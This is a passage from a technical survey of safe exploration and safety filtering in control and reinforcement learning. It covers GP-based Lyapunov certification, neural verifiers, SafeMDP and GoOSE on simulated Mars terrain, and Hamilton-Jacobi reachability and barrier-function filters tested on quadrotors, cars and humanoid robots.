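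The simulations start outside the certified set, so this training needs a model and would be dangerous on the real machine. Richards and colleagues propose using the mean of the GP from the 2017 algorithm as the model, but their experiment did not include a GP. The certified set can also shrink from one update to the next, typically because V stops falling somewhere near the origin, where V is almost flat. The certificate still comes from a grid, so a better shape does not reduce the computation needed in six dimensions.

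In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) replaced the grid with random samples. They trained a Lyapunov network and a controller together, using a neural network that predicts the next state and its own uncertainty. On their simulated pendulum, the safe set grew as the training data increased from 10,000 points to about 90,000, far more than the 50 that the GP had needed. They checked the final sets at 5,000 random states. If none of 5,000 independent samples violates a condition, an engineer can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 0.06% of the sampled volume. The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension, but the guarantee holds only on average over the sampled volume.

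### Certifying without a uniform grid

Later researchers turned to formal verification, which covers every state, including those between samples. According to the history in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Chang and colleagues popularised an approach with two competing components. One trains a controller and a Lyapunov function V on sampled states, while the other searches for states where V fails to decrease and adds them to the training data. The sublevel set is certified once the search proves that no such states remain. However, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the controllers in that early work did not hold the system exactly at the intended resting point, which invalidated the guarantee of convergence.

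Li and colleagues use a verifier that works by *branch and bound*. It calculates an upper limit on V̇ for a whole box of states at once. If the limit is negative, V falls throughout the box and no margin is necessary. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again, so it uses small boxes only where the answer is close. Their results show how far this approach extends:

| System | State variables | What Li and colleagues established | Verification time |
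|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other systems | 2 | V falls throughout the set, except near the resting point | 3–4 seconds |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | One sublevel set is forward invariant | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated runs all converged | No formal proof |

An older verifier, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-variable systems and returned no answer for the cart. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues could verify only that V decreases in a very thin layer around one sublevel set. This shows that the quadrotor cannot leave the set, but not that it settles. That is enough for a safety filter if the set contains no failure states. With twelve variables, a longer search still found states where V increases, although every simulated run converged.

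Li and colleagues also improved the training. They sampled states on both sides of the estimated boundary and enlarged the training area whenever simulated runs that converged went beyond it. With these changes, the certified region for the cart was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one. The cart's final region took up less than 1% of the training area, so almost all uniform random samples would have missed it.

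Hyperlyve (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, November 2026) proved that verifying a common type of Lyapunov function, a neural network with ReLU units, is co-NP-complete. Each ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A state that violates the conditions is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently rule out such states for every network. Hyperlyve makes the problem more manageable by using the fact that these networks divide the state space into regions in which the Lyapunov function V is linear. In each region, the program can check that V is positive by checking only the corners, and the slope of V is constant, which simplifies the check that V falls. A small example with eight units had 16 regions, ten of which contained violations to use in further training. Hyperlyve lists the regions more than 150 times as fast as competing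 tools and has verified systems that other current verifiers could not.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) enlarge the certified region after training by verifying a box around the origin and then checking successive rings outside it, without retraining the network. Their most successful networks keep V between two quadratic functions, μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2. This makes V positive by design but restricts the shape of its sublevel sets. If ν is twice μ, a sublevel set can extend at most twice as far from the origin in one direction as in any other. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. Like Li and colleagues, they leave a small neighbourhood of the origin out of the check, so they can show that the system comes close to its resting point but not that it converges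 to it.

### Unknown dynamics in 2025 and 2026

These verifiers remove much of the restriction on the region's shape and some of the computation the grid requires, but they need the equations of motion. If the mass in those equations is a third too low, as it was for the first pendulum, a correct proof can still certify states from which the real pendulum falls. The verifiers also provide no way to choose the next experiment.

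One way to close this gap is to require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a certain size. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a size limit that may vary from state to state. A GP interval for the model error provides such a limit, so an engineer could in principle learn the error as Berkenkamp and colleagues did and pass the interval to a verifier that handles state-dependent limits. The result would still depend on β, and the proof would be harder because V must decrease under the worst disturbance at every state.

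Work on safe exploration with GPs has continued separately. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) keeps the original combination of a GP for the model error, an initial stabilising linear controller and a required rate of decrease for a Lyapunov function. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives the Lyapunov function a smaller role, where it can supply the initial safe set if it decreases under every sampled model. The algorithm then plans each experiment so that the system stays safe under every model that still fits the data. Its theorem guarantees that it learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in a limited time, wherever it can do so safely.

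*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a finite number of possible dynamics from the GP and requires the policy to be safe under each of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics. The number required by the theory is a worst-case figure, and far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice. Using fewer draws gives up the theoretical guarantee, much as setting β to 2 does.

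All of these methods need a safe place to start. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this requirement among the main practical obstacles for the 2017 algorithm and its successors, along with cautious bounds and the difficulty of tuning GPs for systems with many state variables. For a pendulum, a linear controller designed from a rough model is usually good enough near the upright position. A robot with no resting point to return to, such as a rover crossing unknown ground, needs a different definition of a safe return.

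## SafeMDP and GoOSE on Martian terrain

An engineer tuning a drone can try the certified settings in any order, because every flight starts from the same place. A rover on unknown ground has to drive from one measurement to the next, and every state along the way must be safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to this problem. It defined a safe return as a return to states the algorithm has already certified, since a rover has no resting point.

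Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works on a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and where each action leads. SafeMDP assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that each action taken in a given state has one known outcome. Only the safety function g is unknown, and the rover takes noisy measurements of it as it travels.

### Reaching a state and getting back

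Let S be the set of certified states and P the set of states whose safety value is at or above the threshold h with high confidence, by the same Lipschitz rule as in SafeOpt. Two more sets describe the possible journeys:

- Reach(S) contains S and every state that one action can reach from S.
- Return(P, S) contains S and every state in P from which some sequence of actions leads back to S without leaving P. SafeMDP builds it backwards, first adding the states one action away from S, then those two actions away, until it finds no more.

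The rover may visit only the states that are in all three sets: P, Reach(S) and Return(P, S).

Suppose that h = 0, that S contains A and B, and that the GP gives these intervals:

| State | Interval for g | Actions lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 1.4 | B |
| B | 0.8 to 1.6 | A, C or D |
| C | 0.3 to 2.1 | B |
| D | 0.5 to 1.5 | F |
| E | 0.2 to 1.0 | A |
| F | −0.5 to 1.5 | E |

In the paper's experiments, a state belongs to P if the lower end of its interval is at or above h. Here, every state except F belongs to P. SafeMDP certifies C because it is one move from B and leads back to B. D is also safe and one move from B, but SafeMDP excludes it because its only exit leads to F, which may be unsafe. E has a safe way back to A, but SafeMDP excludes it because the rover can reach E only through F.

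A NeurIPS reviewer of the SafeMDP paper (2016) asked why the rover must be able to return if it is always in a safe state. A rover at D, for example, is safe only until it has to move. Even if a crater's floor were wide enough to drive around on forever, a rover that could not get out would be unable to explore anything outside.

Before SafeMDP, Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also required a way back, considering only policies that can recover from any visited state with high probability. Their method solves a large linear program at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it handles the uncertain safety values separately from the known transitions between states.

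### How SafeMDP chooses the next measurement

SafeMDP repeats four steps:

1. It updates the confidence intervals, which can only shrink, and finds the states that the rover may visit.
2. As in SafeOpt, it looks among these states for expanders, where a good reading could certify a state outside P.
3. It sends the rover to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest safe path.
4. It measures g there and updates the GP.

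It stops when there are no expanders left or when the widest of their intervals is at most ε.

In the example, let the Lipschitz constant be 1, and let F be at distance 1.5 from C, 2 from B and 3 from A. A value of 2.1 at C would guarantee at least 0.6 at F. A value of 1.6 at B would guarantee only −0.4, and A is too far from F to help. The rover therefore drives to C. Suppose the reading there raises the lower end of F's interval to 0.1. F is now in P, which opens a safe route from D through F and E to A, so D is no longer a dead end. Since Reach(S) extends only one move beyond S, SafeMDP needs three updates to add D, F and E.

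The theorem makes the same assumptions about g as SafeOpt's and also requires that the rover can travel between any two states in the initial safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the rover passes through is safe. After finitely many measurements, SafeMDP has also certified every state that it could have reached if it had known g to within ε. The bound on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's. It doesn't limit how far the rover drives, which can be a long way because the widest interval may be at the far end of the map.

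### The crater test

Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 m. The terrain heights came from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and had a resolution of one metre. Each square metre was a state with four possible moves. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, the same limit as the Mars Science Laboratory rover.

Here safety depends on the move, so the researchers inserted an extra state for each one. If H is the height of the ground, the safety value of a move from s to s′ is

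g(s, s′) = H(s) − H(s′),

with a threshold of −tan 25°, or −0.47 m for a one-metre move. Climbing more than 0.47 m is therefore unsafe, while driving down is always allowed. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

The GP modelled the heights with a prior standard deviation of 10 m and a length scale of 14.5 m. The heights of neighbouring squares therefore have a correlation of about 0.996, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.9 m, which is still too large to certify any move without measurements.

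Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Made no unsafe move but explored only a small part of the area |
| SafeMDP without the return condition | Soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Most uncertain move anywhere, safe or not | Drove over the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
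| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 instead of using the theorem's value, which makes the multiplier √β equal to 1.41 standard deviations. Under the GP, a move at the edge of the certified set then has about an 8% chance of being steeper than 25°. They chose this value to make each iteration safe, not the whole run. The 25° threshold provided some extra protection because the rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, or 0.58 m per metre.

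The test shows that SafeMDP needs both its expanders and its return condition. However, it covers only one map, and the researchers tuned the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how much safety would suffer if the kernel settings were wrong. Two reviewers also noted that the paper did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although both had similar Mars tests.

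### Learning only what the goal requires

SafeMDP is designed to map the whole safe region, even if the rover only needs to reach one place. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) avoid this in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* with GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration). A separate algorithm, called the oracle, proposes destinations and may ignore safety. GoOSE investigates a destination's safety only after the oracle has proposed it.

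It keeps two sets. The *pessimistic safe set* contains the states that are safe, reachable and returnable if g is as low as the confidence intervals allow. The *optimistic safe set* contains those that would qualify if g were as high as the intervals allow, less a tolerance ε. The rover may drive only in the pessimistic set, and the oracle may propose only states in the optimistic set. GoOSE then proceeds as follows:

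1. If the proposed destination is in the pessimistic set, the rover goes there.
2. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the states in the optimistic set whose own safety is still uncertain. When the rover has a fixed goal, the highest rank goes to the state with the lowest estimated cost for a route from the start to the goal through it.
3. It finds the highest-ranked state that a measurement inside the pessimistic set could certify. Among the places where such a measurement is possible, it chooses the one with the widest interval.
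4. It updates both sets and repeats the process until the destination enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If the destination drops out, the oracle proposes another.

Before the reading at C, the pessimistic set is {A, B, C}, and the optimistic set contains all six states if ε is small. If the oracle proposes B, the rover drives there and never tests F, whereas SafeMDP would send it to C first. If the oracle proposes E, GoOSE measures at C because F is the only uncertain state on the route. If the reading is good, GoOSE certifies D, F and E in a single update, because it follows chains of safe moves to their end. If the reading rules F out, D and E also leave the optimistic set, and the oracle has to choose another destination.

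GoOSE's theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ whatever ranking it uses, and in the worst case it needs about as many measurements as full exploration. The theorem derives the Lipschitz constant from the bound B on the RKHS norm, because a function with norm at most B changes between x and x′ by at most B times the kernel distance √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)). The engineer therefore doesn't have to supply a Lipschitz constant, but both the constant and the GP's intervals depend on B, as they did for the pendulum. The experiments used neither B nor the Lipschitz constant and relied on the GP's intervals alone, with a multiplier of 3.

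### How many samples GoOSE saves

For the second Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues used maps of 16 locations, with four pairs of start and goal on each. The squares were now 10 m wide, and each map was 100 to 150 squares across. They compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and with SEO, an algorithm by Wachi and colleagues that looks for low-cost paths but cannot guarantee to find one. The table gives averages as a percentage of SafeMDP's results:

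| Algorithm | Samples before the first path | Cost of the exploration route | Computing time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

In 800 artificial worlds, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE. Much of the difference comes from GoOSE's knowledge of the goal, which SafeMDP cannot use. On Mars, SEO's exploration routes have about one eighteenth the path cost of GoOSE's, which could matter more than the number of samples for a rover that spends most of its time driving. Turchetta and colleagues suggest shortening GoOSE's routes by ranking distant states lower.

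The 2019 test also made returning easier by using the absolute slope as the safety value. A steep descent was as unsafe as a steep climb, so the rover could reverse every safe move and could not get trapped in a crater like the one in 2016. The test compared samples, cost and computing time, but not safety violations.

GoOSE can also tune controllers, which doesn't require travel between test points. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two. The gap between the average trial's score and the best safely reachable score closed faster with GoOSE. Its advantage was greater with two variables, because the safe region has a longer boundary and the other algorithms use trials on parts of that boundary far from the optimum. Turchetta and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not give a percentage saving.

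### Ground that gives no warning

SafeMDP and GoOSE both need a safety value that gets worse gradually as the rover approaches danger, unlike the score in the quadrotor experiment that ended in a crash. Height works well because the rover can measure it on safe ground and the GP can extrapolate it to the next square. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that many safety functions change abruptly, for example when a robot hits an obstacle or its arm reaches a joint limit.

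Loose sand is a harder case than a slope because it can look firm. *Safe Active Navigation and Exploration* (2025) cites the rover Spirit, which became trapped, as an example of the limits of vision. Its method, SAEGT, estimates how passable the ground is from how a robot's legs interact with it, and uses a GP to find the safe region and its frontier. In simulation, the robot reached its goal safely without using vision.

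### Random and unknown motion

A rover that slips may miss its target. Suppose the move from B to C in the example ends at D one time in ten. SafeMDP would still plan the move as if it always succeeded, and the rover could end up in the dead end. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to random moves with known probabilities. Its algorithm allows a move only if every possible outcome is a safe state with a safe way back, so it would forbid the move to C until F was certified.

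The definition of returning also changes, because no single path is certain to succeed. Each action on the way back must have some chance of bringing the robot closer to the certified set and no chance of taking it outside the returnable states. If an action succeeds with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the robot needs about three attempts on average and eventually succeeds with probability 1.

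Shinde and colleagues simulated 80 runs in eight environments with hazards such as craters and quicksand. The robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. A version of GoOSE that checked each intended state before moving entered an unsafe state in 65% of the runs and reached the goal in the rest. The new algorithm reached the goal in all 80 runs without a violation. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3.7%.

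The guarantee is weaker when positions vary continuously. Shinde and colleagues model slipping as Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so no move can keep every possible outcome inside a bounded safe region. Their continuous version estimates the mean and standard deviation of the safety value over all the places where the robot might arrive. It also no longer guarantees that the robot can return. It had violations in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with 49.8% for the GoOSE baseline, and reached the goal in 70%. Most of the remaining runs ended in a safe state away from the goal. A variant that lowers the confidence multiplier whenever it finds no new target reached the goal in 88% of runs, but violations rose to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poor GP settings.

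They also applied the method to a robot arm that has to push objects aside without tipping them over. An object's tilt doesn't change until the arm touches it, so they added a term to the safety function that rises as the arm gets closer. In 55 simulated runs, the GoOSE baseline violated the safety constraint in 51%, while the new method did so in 3.6% or none, depending on how much randomness it assumed. In tests with a real arm, the method guided it through weighted Pringles cans in two layouts and kept their tilt within the limit.

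This algorithm still needs the probabilities of each outcome, which the method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* learns from data instead.

### Beyond a finite map

A finite list of states grows as quickly with each extra variable as the grids for LSE and the pendulum do. With 36 headings and ten speeds for each of its 8,400 squares, the first Mars map would have about three million states, and the algorithm would have to check the return condition for all of them after every measurement. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) also describes the computation needed for discretisation as a bottleneck. Its algorithm, SageMPC, uses optimal control to plan continuous motion and learns the unknown constraints with a GP. Under its assumptions, the system stays safe at all times and finishes exploring in finite time, and it can limit its exploration to what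 a task requires.

The Lyapunov-based method in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* also works without a grid. At each time step, it looks for the action closest to its linear controller's action that still lowers the Lyapunov function at the required rate. If no available action meets this condition, the method can violate it at a penalty, so the controller always has an action to apply. However, an action that violates the condition has no safety certificate.

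## Reachability analysis as a safety filter for a learning quadrotor

To be safe, a quadrotor learning to change altitude only has to stay off the floor and the ceiling. It does not have to settle at a resting point or return to a known place. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis calculates the states from which the drone can always avoid both surfaces, given a model of the drone and a limit on the model's error. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014) estimated this limit from flight data and used the resulting safe set to constrain a learning controller.

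### The worst margin along a trajectory

The analysis starts with a function l(x) that is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. For the car in front of the wall, l is the distance d, and for the drone it can be the distance to the floor or ceiling, whichever is nearer. The state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, u, w), where u is the action and w is a disturbance. The engineer does not know w, only a set D(x) that contains it.

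The *value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that occurs along the trajectory from x when the controller tries to keep this minimum high and the disturbance always takes its most harmful value:

V(x) = max over u, min over w, of the lowest l(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

If V(x) is zero or positive, the controller can avoid failure forever under any disturbance that stays within D. The safe set is therefore the zero superlevel set of V.

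A computer finds V by working backwards in time. It begins with V = l, which is correct when no time remains. At every state it then replaces V with the smaller of two numbers: the present margin l(x), and the best value that the controller can guarantee one step later. It repeats this until the values stop changing. For the car at 20 m/s with a braking limit of 8 m/s² and no disturbance, the values develop like this:

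| Time looked ahead | V at 30 m from the wall | V at 20 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 20 m |
| 1 s | 14 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 6 m | −4 m |
| 3 s or more | 5 m | −5 m |

The final values match the earlier formula g = d − v²/(2a).

In continuous time, the converged value function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

min{ l(x) − V(x), max over u, min over w, of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, w) } = 0.

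Suppose a wet road can reduce the car's deceleration by up to W. In the worst case the car brakes at a − W, so V = d − v²/(2(a − W)). For a moving car, l − V is positive, so the second term has to be zero. It is zero because, under full braking and the worst disturbance, d and v²/(2(a − W)) both shrink at the rate v, so V stays constant. With a = 8 m/s² and W = 3 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 25 m without the disturbance.

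### The switching filter

As with the braking car, the learner may choose any action while V(x) is positive. Otherwise the filter applies the backup policy, here the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. Fisac and colleagues note that a smaller correction would be enough in principle, since V only has to stop falling. They prefer the strongest correction because it adds some margin in case the model is wrong.

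The backup policy also keeps the system inside every smaller set V ≥ α with α > 0. A trajectory can leave such a set only by crossing its boundary, so the system stays safe even if the model is wrong inside the set, as long as the limit on the disturbance is correct on the boundary.

### Learning the disturbance from flight data

If D is too large, the safe set may be empty or too small for the learner to do anything useful, but if D is too small, the filter acts too late. For example, an engineer who assumes W = 1 for the car would let it get as close as 28.6 m to the wall at 20 m/s before braking. If the true loss of braking is 2 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop and hits the wall at about 7.6 m/s.

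As in the pendulum experiments, a GP modeled the error of the engineer's model, in this case the difference between the drone's measured and predicted vertical acceleration. Akametalu and colleagues set D(x) to the interval μ(x) ± 2σ(x) at each point of a grid. The computer then solved for V again, which gave a new safe set and a new backup policy.

The pendulum algorithm chose where to measure, but the drone takes readings wherever the learner flies, so the intervals can be narrow in one part of the safe set and poor in another. Their 95% guarantee also applies to each point separately, not to a whole boundary at once.

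### When measurements contradict the model

New readings can show that an interval is unreliable before the computer has calculated a new safe set, so Akametalu and colleagues compare each reading with the interval at that state. Their reliability margin is 1 at the centre of the interval, 0 at its edge and negative outside. If the margin drops to a chosen level, such as 0.1, the filter raises its threshold from zero to the current value of V.

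Suppose the interval for the car's loss of braking runs from 0 to 2 m/s². The car measures a loss of 1.95 m/s² at a state where V is 6 m, so the reliability margin is 0.05. From then on, the filter applies full braking whenever V is 6 m or less. The threshold can rise but cannot fall until the GP produces a new model. The drone will stay safe if the intervals are correct along the boundary of at least one set V ≥ α, with α between zero and the current value of V.

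Fisac and colleagues replaced the reliability margin with a probability. They use the latest readings to update the GP and calculate the chance that the disturbance at the current state lies in the old interval. This chance is 95% when the interval is new, and drops to about 68% if later readings move the mean by 1.5 standard deviations. When the chance falls below a chosen level, the backup policy takes over and steers towards higher values of V, and so into a smaller superlevel set. This rule does not fix a new threshold as the 2014 rule did, and the learner regains control as soon as confidence recovers.

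This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger version that calculates the probability that the intervals are correct along a whole boundary. The numerical methods they cite handle only about 25 points at once, and the flights used the local check.

### The quadrotor flights

Both studies controlled only the drone's vertical motion and measured its position with a motion-capture system. In the 2014 study, a 60-second target path deliberately led the drone beyond its altitude limits of 0.5 m and 2.8 m. The first flight used a wide, cautious interval for the disturbance. A GP fitted after that flight gave a safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second flight, a reading came close to the edge of its interval and the filter shrank the set. The filter shrank the set several times during the flight, and the drone stayed within its limits. With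 the additional data, the GP gave a set between the first two in size.

Akametalu and colleagues then started with an interval ten times narrower than the cautious one. Without the online check, the drone left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, the filter kept raising its threshold until the drone had retreated to the state with the highest V. The drone stayed there until a new model was ready. The theorem did not cover this flight, because the model was wrong everywhere.

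Fisac and colleagues began their first flight with a learner whose control gains were all zero. The drone was in free fall until the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while, control switched between the learner and the filter near the safe region's boundary. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The filter assumed a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² throughout, and the drone never crashed.

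The drone updated its safe set during another flight. The first update used 10 seconds of data, took about two seconds to compute and produced a set that was too large. The online check detected the poor predictions and kept the drone away from the floor. An update based on 20 seconds of data corrected the set, and the check did not intervene again.

The last experiment tested a disturbance that the model did not include. After 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it detected the disturbance and avoided the area for the rest of the flight.

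These comparisons are good evidence that the check prevented crashes, because the flights with and without it used the same initial model. But the studies report single flights, which cannot show how often the check would fail. The fan was also a favourable case, because the researchers angled it upwards so that its effect grew as the drone descended, giving the drone a warning. A disturbance that began abruptly just above the floor might leave the backup policy too little room to recover.

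### Larger systems and wrong models

The drone's model had only two state variables in the later study and three in the earlier one. The computation needed to solve for V grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the practical limit of the grid at six. The GP's computation time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Running the filter takes little computation because the drone only looks up V and the backup action in a table.

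For larger systems, researchers approximate V with a neural network, which adds further error. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car with eight state variables. The network takes tyre-road friction as an input, so the safe set changes with the assumed friction.

In simulation, the car stayed in its lane in every run when the assumed friction coefficient was correct or off by about 0.1. With a true coefficient of 0.92, an error of 0.2 led to violations in 40% of runs if the assumed value was too low and 43% if it was too high. An error of 0.3 led to violations in about 90%. Assuming too little grip was no safer at this friction level. It made the filter intervene more often, and Sahin and colleagues explain that its commands could themselves push the car out of its lane. On a more slippery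 road, with a true coefficient of 0.72, violations occurred in 73% of runs when the assumed value was 0.92 and in 17% when it was 0.52.

They also tested the filter on a full-size car, with a professional driver who was trying to leave the lane. The car stayed in the lane in every session, even at accelerations close to 1 g. The assumed friction coefficients were between 0.80 and 1.00 and the actual coefficient was 0.92, so these sessions did not test the larger errors that had caused violations in simulation.

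### Making sure that a safe action exists

A filter that relies on a GP can reach a state where it cannot certify any action, because either the machine's actuators are too weak or the GP is too uncertain. Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, rule out both problems before the learner starts.

Their filter uses a *safety index*, which for the car can be kv − d. The index must not be positive, so the car has to stay at least kv from the wall. With k = 0.1 s, the car could drive at 20 m/s 2 m from the wall, and no action would then keep the index from rising above zero. Under full braking, kv falls at the rate ka and d falls at the rate v, so k must be at least v/a, or 2.5 s at this speed. The car then has to stay 50 m away, twice its braking distance. This index does not require solving for V, but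 it excludes part of the safe set.

To limit the GP's uncertainty, Zhao and colleagues choose its training data themselves. They place a grid over the state space and, at each grid point, look for an action that clearly slows the approach to the obstacle or speeds up the retreat from it. They record the state that follows and train the GP on these transitions. If the grid is too coarse for the error bounds, they make it finer and start again. Finally, they choose a k large enough for every grid point. Their theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every state has an action the filter can certify. It assumes noise-free data, known Lipschitz constants and a machine that can push away from the obstacle in every state.

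The researchers tested this on a simulated two-joint robot arm next to a wall. The final grid had 2,516 points and gave k = 2.54. With k = 0.1, many arm positions had states without a safe action, while with k = 2.54 the researchers found no such positions. The arm stayed safe in two runs, but each lasted only two seconds (2,000 one-millisecond steps).

The data set has to cover the whole grid, including states close to a collision, so a simulator is the natural place to collect it. The grid also limits the method to small systems. For larger simulated robots, Zhao and colleagues used a *deep GP*, an approximation based on neural networks that doesn't preserve the guarantee. Their filtered learner still had about 1% as many violations as the same learner without a filter.

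### What the learner learns under a filter

A safety filter changes the experience a controller learns from. Suppose a learning car reaches the edge of its safe set. Whether it tries to coast, accelerate or brake gently, the filter brakes fully and the outcome is the same, so the car cannot learn which action was the least bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this loss of information *action aliasing*. Fisac and colleagues saw the effect in their first flight, where frequent interventions slowed the drone's learning.

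Akametalu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the term −c·log(V − α) to the learner's cost, where c is a weight and α is the filter's current threshold. The cost rises steeply near the boundary, which discourages the learner from approaching it. In a simulation where a cart had to swing up a pole on a one-metre track, the learner mastered the task faster with this term, and the filter intervened less often.

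The filter also affects which action the learner should store. According to *Safety Filtering While Training*, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's actions must store the action it proposed, not the one the filter applied, which in effect makes the filter part of the environment. An algorithm that can learn from other controllers may store either. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that replacing unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, but that a simple change solves the problem.

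A safety filter does not have to reduce the learner's final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves this for a filter that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, and that stays on after training. Its experiments with a simulated car used approximate filters. One of them simulated each proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. The filtered learners had no safety violations in training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

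### Training with a filter and running without one

Some researchers want to remove the filter after training, for example because a walking robot has little spare computing power and noisy sensors. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot with a filter and then removed it. The safe set was specified by hand instead of estimated from samples. It contains the states where a *control barrier function* h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, is at least zero. The filter requires h to fall no faster than αh, where α is a chosen rate.

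With α = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 m from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 1 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. The filter computes this correction with a short formula, so it adds little to the training time. The learner also receives a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, which teaches it to propose safe actions itself.

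Yang and colleagues tested four versions on a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Success with filter on afterwards | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The learner trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a learner trained with no protection. Most of the safety that remained without a filter came from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training. It also helped when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. The version trained with both then succeeded 91.7% of the time without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. Even in the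 undisturbed task, though, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to more than 7%.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy avoided obstacles without a filter, even when the operator's commands would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a policy trained without the barrier function caught its feet. Yang and colleagues do not give success rates for the real robot.

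For obstacles, their filter treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly. This can be dangerous. With α = 1 per second, the rule would allow the car to travel at 20 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall, although it needs 25 m to stop. To account for the braking limit at this speed, α must be at most 0.4 per second, which again means the car must be at least 50 m from the wall.

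In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a simulated point with limited acceleration. The point had to stay within a fixed interval, but its reward encouraged it to leave. With a filter that ignored the acceleration limit, the point left the interval in every run at α = 3. At α = 0.5 it was almost always safe but earned less reward. Their own filter learns an approximation of the reachability value function and stays on after training. With this filter, the point had no violations and earned close to the best possible reward.

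The difference was much smaller for a simulated humanoid walking near protected areas. A filter that ignored the acceleration limit kept the robot out of these areas in 99.71% of runs, compared with 99.95% for the new filter, and the rewards were almost the same. The simpler model probably worked so well because a walking robot can stop within a short distance. When the researchers pushed the robot, it stayed out of the protected areas in 21.5% of runs without a filter, 84.5% with the best of the simpler filters, and 85.5% with the new one. In the runs where every method failed, the new filter had the smallest average intrusion, and the robot sometimes gave up its balance to fall away from the person it was meant to protect.

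## Learning the safe set from runs that include failures

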